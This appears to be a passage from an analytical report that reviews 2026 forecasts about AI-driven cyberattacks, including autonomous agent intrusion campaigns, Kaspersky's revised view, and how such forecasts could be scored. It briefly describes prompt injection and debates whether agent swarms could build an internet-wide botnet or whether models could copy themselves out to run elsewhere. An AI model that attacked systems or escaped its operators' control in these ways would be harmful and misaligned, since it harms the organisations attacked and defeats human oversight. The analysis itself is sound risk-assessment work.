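The NCSC's prediction, cited in Blaze Media's *A secret bot army is phishing, scamming, and sabotaging our lives*, was modest and came true early. By November 2026, Google had found an attacker's server that turned published fixes into exploits without human involvement.

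The main sceptical prediction, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, gave no date. The article argued that attackers would have to check AI output by hand for invented results, and that AI companies could end an attack by closing the account. Both obstacles mattered less than it predicted. The operator in the Cairn campaign could leave errors unchecked because each attempt cost about $4, and most ARTEX users chose models with few visible guardrails. But the article did expect AI to help attackers find flaws and write exploits, and the "Yet" in its title allowed that AI-powered attacks could become a serious threat later.

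Kogan wrote that there was no credible evidence of attackers using AI systems that could explore a network unattended. This claim is not in the table because it described the present rather than the future. It held up better than his claim that agents could not chain complex actions. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) still described AI as carrying out parts of intrusions. The Cairn agents, which worked alone for hours, did not begin their campaign until late September.

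Predictions of damage have a poorer record. In BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026*, Degioanni was right about automated exploitation and may have been right about zero-days, which rose from 8 to 11 a month by Google's count. He was wrong about "dark AI", because forum members found those products disappointing and the best-documented attackers used mainstream models or open testing tools. His colleague Michael Clark predicted that thieves would switch from stealing access to AI models to stealing computing power, but the largest ARTEX campaign that Amazon saw was still about stolen access keys.

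Medairy's 60 days ended on 23 May. Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026) doesn't record how many attacks he would have counted as a wave. Google had announced one relevant case by then. Incident responders saw their surge in October, so he was about five months early if the October surge counts as the wave.

Soroko's prediction is the best worded of the ten, because a publicly acknowledged breach would be easy to recognise. It concerns prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. The best-known break-ins of 2026 began in other ways, such as through stolen credentials and unpatched flaws, so he will probably be wrong. Goldilock's prediction is harder to judge. CyberStrikeAI lets a model choose an intruder's commands, but Kaspersky's researchers said that well-configured defences could detect it.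 It is also not the self-spreading worm that Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025) describes. Goldilock sells a switch for disconnecting systems under attack, so it stood to gain from the warning.

Hultquist told Computertrends (*John Hultquist, Google*) that he would also be surprised if there were not many models like Mythos within a year. American companies had released several by September. His prediction of a Chinese equivalent looks less certain, because as of July Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos's April result on the range.

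In this small set, people who predicted AI capabilities tended to expect them too late, while people who predicted waves of damage tended to expect them too soon. The table can't show which profession forecasts better, because eight of the ten predictions come from the security side. AI safety researchers more often publish trends, such as the doubling of time horizons, or estimates of what would follow if models reached a certain level.

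### Eugene Kaspersky changes his mind

At a company event in 2025, Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive of the security company Kaspersky, said that attacks using AI would grow over the next five years, and drew graphs to show it. The first reports of AI in new attacks, including help with unusually intricate malicious code, appeared within a month of his talk. In a November 2026 column for the Russian magazine Expert, he admitted that his forecast had been too slow, writing that criminals had done in less than two years what he had expected to take five.

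He was right about the direction but wrong about the pace. He doesn't give the numbers on his graphs, so readers can't check how far criminals are ahead of what the graphs show.

He also stopped arguing that language models were harmless by themselves. He had reasoned that an AI won't press the red button if nobody allows it to. He changed his mind because of agents, which may well press the button if it is among their tools and their limits are too loose. He added that attackers had already learned to exploit this.

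Kaspersky changed his forecast because of reported attacks, the kind of evidence practitioners usually ask for. The column mentions no capability evaluation. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, dates the column to 23 November and points out that his own company had supplied a good example three weeks earlier with its study of CyberStrikeAI.

Kaspersky still doesn't believe that agents will set out to destroy or conquer humanity in the coming years, as machines do in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and he doubts that they will replace it. Punto Informatico's *Kaspersky* contrasts his calm with the much darker view of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Kaspersky also still thinks that defenders can cope. In his view, no system is invulnerable, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than it brings in. Besides his own company's technology, he recommends treating models as untrusted,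 isolating the parts of a system from one another and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible.

His confidence has limits. He calls it alarming that people don't always understand what agents are doing or why. He was also delaying the slides for a talk in late autumn because he expected a month of news to make them out of date.

On 30 November, his company published its forecasts for 2027, which CNews reported. It expects attacks with AI agents to become routine, with a person setting the goal and the agent choosing how to reach it. It also expects some small bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to close because they receive too many poor reports. It expects false reports to become harder to tell from real ones. Daniel Stenberg's experience at curl suggests otherwise, since false reports there had almost disappeared by autumn.

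Others moved in the same direction as Kaspersky. Snorre Fagerland, for example, had assumed that agents would need supervision until he watched the Cairn campaign. AI safety researchers who publicly became less worried are harder to find. Epoch AI came close when it examined whether people had overhyped Mythos and found a clear advance in writing exploits but not necessarily in finding flaws. This narrowed one claim but didn't reverse an earlier position. Models kept exceeding expectations in 2026, which gave worried people little reason to relax. But people who stop worrying may also see less reason to write about it, so public reversals could look one-sided even if private opinions moved both ways.

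### Forecasts still open

It is too early to judge several forecasts from the autumn of 2026. According to AzerNEWS's *AI experts warn of potential major cyberattack in coming months*, Axios reported in October that AI companies were preparing for a large incident that might disrupt electricity, water and financial services. OpenAI said it was testing some scenarios but did not consider them inevitable. Mowshowitz heard similar expectations at a small conference that month. Some attendees worried that people might have to assume an attacker controlled any phone connected to the internet, and several urged the others to prepare for power and water outages.

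In November 2026, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, for Axios, that cyber disruption would become "like weather" in 2027. They cited *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (2026) by Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund.

| Forecast | Whose view it is | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| A major incident could come within 6 to 12 months (Axios, October) | AI experts whom Axios surveyed | October 2027 |
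| A severely hostile internet within 6 to 12 months (conference, October) | Many of the people at one small conference | October 2027 |
| A one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within a year (Bridgewater, November) | The fund itself | 13 November 2027 |
| Constant, highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months (Axios, November) | More than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security | May 2028 |

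None of these groups is a random sample. Reporters call people they know, and people may attend a small conference partly because they share its concerns. The forecasts may also not be independent, because Amodei had published his own forecast of 6 to 12 months in September, and the conference guests and the experts who spoke to Axios had probably read it.

VandeHei and Allen write that their 50 leaders all agreed, though they ranged from people who want AI to advance as fast as possible to people who want to shut it down. Such wide agreement may mean that the evidence is very strong, or that the statement was too vague for anyone to reject. Some of the leaders, such as Booz Allen head Horacio Rozanski, also sell cyber protection. The column's tone was more alarming than its sources' views. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the sources did not consider a catastrophe inevitable. They thought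 that an attacker would probably have to be a state to black out a whole region, and that the country's thousands of separate power companies might limit the effects.

Bridgewater's forecast is the only one of the four with a probability. The fund argues that defenders have to fix every serious flaw while attackers need only one, and that AI helps attackers strike after a fix is released but before defenders install it. It also says that exploited zero-days have roughly doubled since the release of the first open models with real hacking skill. Google's count shows a smaller rise, though the two counts may not cover the same period. Bridgewater has a reason to act on incomplete evidence, because an investor who waits for proof of a damaging attack will sell too late.

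The history of cyber operations is a reason to start with a probability below one in three. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that these operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists and officials long expected. But he expects AI to change this, mainly because a shortage of experts has kept attackers from running sophisticated operations at scale, and AI agents can do some of the experts' work.

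Amodei warned that a swarm of agents like the one at Hugging Face could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) capable of taking over the internet. This warning drew the most direct reply from practitioners. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, called it "not a credible warning" and objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police.

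Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, went further and said there was zero chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves out and run elsewhere, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. That is a strong answer to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that a model would copy itself to thousands of computers. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems throughout and didn't have to move their model.

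### Why both sides could claim November

*America's Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (Al-Aqidi, 2026) lists the American failures of mid-November. A Microsoft outage affected email on 12 November, and a technical fault halted flight departures nationwide the next day. Bank customers and an airline had trouble on the 16th, and a software patch disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency on the 17th. Officials told Congress on 18 November that they had found no evidence that the failures were connected or resulted from a coordinated attack.

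VandeHei and Allen called these failures a mild preview of what experts expected, and anyone who had predicted disruption from AI could say they were right. Most of the failures seemed to come from organisations rushing to secure their systems, which Senator Mark Warner blamed on AI finding flaws in so many systems at once. Sceptics could also say they were right, because nobody had attacked anything and the nationwide blackout that people predicted online never happened.

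Marcus Rogers of Purdue University treated even the innocent explanation as a warning, asking in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) how much easier a deliberate attack would be if a tiny human error could do so much. The question is reasonable, but it means that neither an attack nor the absence of one would count against the forecast.

The two sides would need to agree on what to count before more data could settle the matter. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas of the US cybersecurity agency CISA compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". He acknowledged that the flight stoppage and the Microsoft failure were big events, which a count of outages can easily hide. Karas also took AI seriously. Three of his testers, with 60 years of experience between them, couldn't work out how an AI had run commands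 through a web application.

### A forecast that someone could score

A forecast can be checked only if it has a date, a threshold and an agreed source of data. In October 2023, Anne Neuberger, then the top US cyber official, said that cybercrime would cost the world more than $23 trillion by 2027, according to Mint's *Unexpectedly, the cost of big cyber-attacks is falling*. Her forecast has a date and a threshold but no agreed way to measure the cost, so people will still be able to argue about whether it was right after 2027 is over.

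Insurers have a useful distinction for setting a threshold. Mican, in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, separates the frequent, smaller losses that insurers pay from their earnings from rare systemic attacks, which spread from one organisation or a small group to thousands. With that distinction, Bridgewater's forecast could become this question:

> Between 14 November 2026 and 13 November 2027, will a single cyberattack affect at least 1,000 organisations and cause at least $50 billion in economic losses worldwide? The answer is yes if, by 13 May 2028, the US or British government has said that the attack was deliberate, and Moody's has published estimates that reach both thresholds. If Moody's publishes no estimates, the median estimates of other companies that model cyber losses for insurers count instead. Otherwise, the answer is no.

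The $50 billion figure is invented, because Bridgewater's sentence contains no threshold for "destabilizing" damage. It is about five times the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017. The condition that the attack be deliberate excludes failures like those in November, which would need a separate question. AI's role in the attack would also need its own question, because investigators often can't tell whether an agent chose the commands.

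A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose Bridgewater applies its one-in-three chance to this question and a sceptic says 5%. If the attack happens, Bridgewater scores 0.44 and the sceptic 0.90. If it doesn't, Bridgewater scores 0.11 and the sceptic almost zero.

One result would not settle who had judged the risk better. Someone who began by trusting both forecasts equally would be 87% confident in Bridgewater's after an attack, but only 59% confident in the sceptic's after a year without one. Even if Bridgewater's estimate is exactly right, there is a two-in-three chance that the year will pass without such an attack, and many people will then conclude the fund was wrong. More attacks would probably count if the same question were asked with thresholds of $1 billion and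 $10 billion.
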